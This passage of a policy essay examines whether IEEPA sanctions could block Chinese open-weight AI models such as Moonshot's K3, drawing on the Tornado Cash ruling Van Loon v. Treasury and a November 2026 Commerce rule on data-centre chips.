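A second limit is that IEEPA lets the government block only property, and only when a foreign country or national has an interest in it.

In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixed users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The service ran on smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of computers maintain. In 2020 Tornado Cash's developers permanently gave up the power to change or remove the most important of these programs. Six users who wanted to keep using the service for lawful purposes sued the Treasury.

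In November 2024, the Fifth Circuit ruled for the plaintiffs in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a challenge to the sanctions on Tornado Cash. Judge Don Willett reasoned that property has to be something a person can own, and that ownership includes the ability to keep others out. Nobody could alter or remove the Tornado Cash programs at issue or stop anyone from using them, so they were not property that the Treasury could block. Even under the sanctions, anyone with an internet connection could still use them. Willett recognised that the law was out of date but left it to Congress to change. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

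Moonshot resembles Tornado Cash's developers in that it cannot alter or recall other people's copies of K3. But each copy sits on a disk whose owner can delete it or refuse to share it. Moonshot's licence terms also suggest that it claims to own something. The Treasury could argue that Moonshot has an interest in every copy if copyright protects the weights, but its case is weaker without that protection.

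GLM-5.2 would be harder to block on property grounds. Lawfare notes that Zhipu released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. Zhipu may still hold a copyright, but it has given up nearly all the control that a copyright owner normally has.

Even a broad reading of *Van Loon* would protect only the files. The Treasury could still sanction Moonshot itself, freeze its American assets and forbid Americans to pay it. The decision is binding only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and because it interprets a statute, Congress could override it by amending that statute. It also does not limit the Commerce Department's export controls, which do not depend on who owns the exported item.

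### Chips and the November 2026 rule

Chips are physical, so a government can stop a shipment in a way it cannot stop a download. But Chinese developers rented computing time on Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which the rules on shipments did not prevent.

On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department closed much of this gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an interim rule now requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A Malaysian data centre would therefore need American permission to obtain Nvidia chips that it planned to rent to Moonshot. Because the rule covers the chips' destination and use, the department does not have to argue that remote access is an export.

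The rule seems likely to slow Chinese developers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may not appear until 2027. These are forecasts from the rule's first days, and the developers may find other suppliers or more efficient methods.

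A longer interval between open-weight releases widens the gap with closed models most just before the next release. Suppose each new Moonshot model is about three months behind the best closed model on the day it comes out. The gap would grow to about nine months before the next release if Moonshot released a model every six months, and to about 15 if it released one every 12 months. A government could use the extra six months to fix vulnerable software before attackers get a better open model.

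The rule doesn't affect K3 or K3.1 Pro, which people outside China can keep running on chips they already have. It also doesn't slow American developers of open models. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind the best closed models in early December, only 84 days further behind than K3.1 Pro. Even if every Chinese developer had stopped releasing weights, anyone could still have downloaded a model about six months behind the frontier. To widen that gap much, the United States would have to restrict releases by its own companies.
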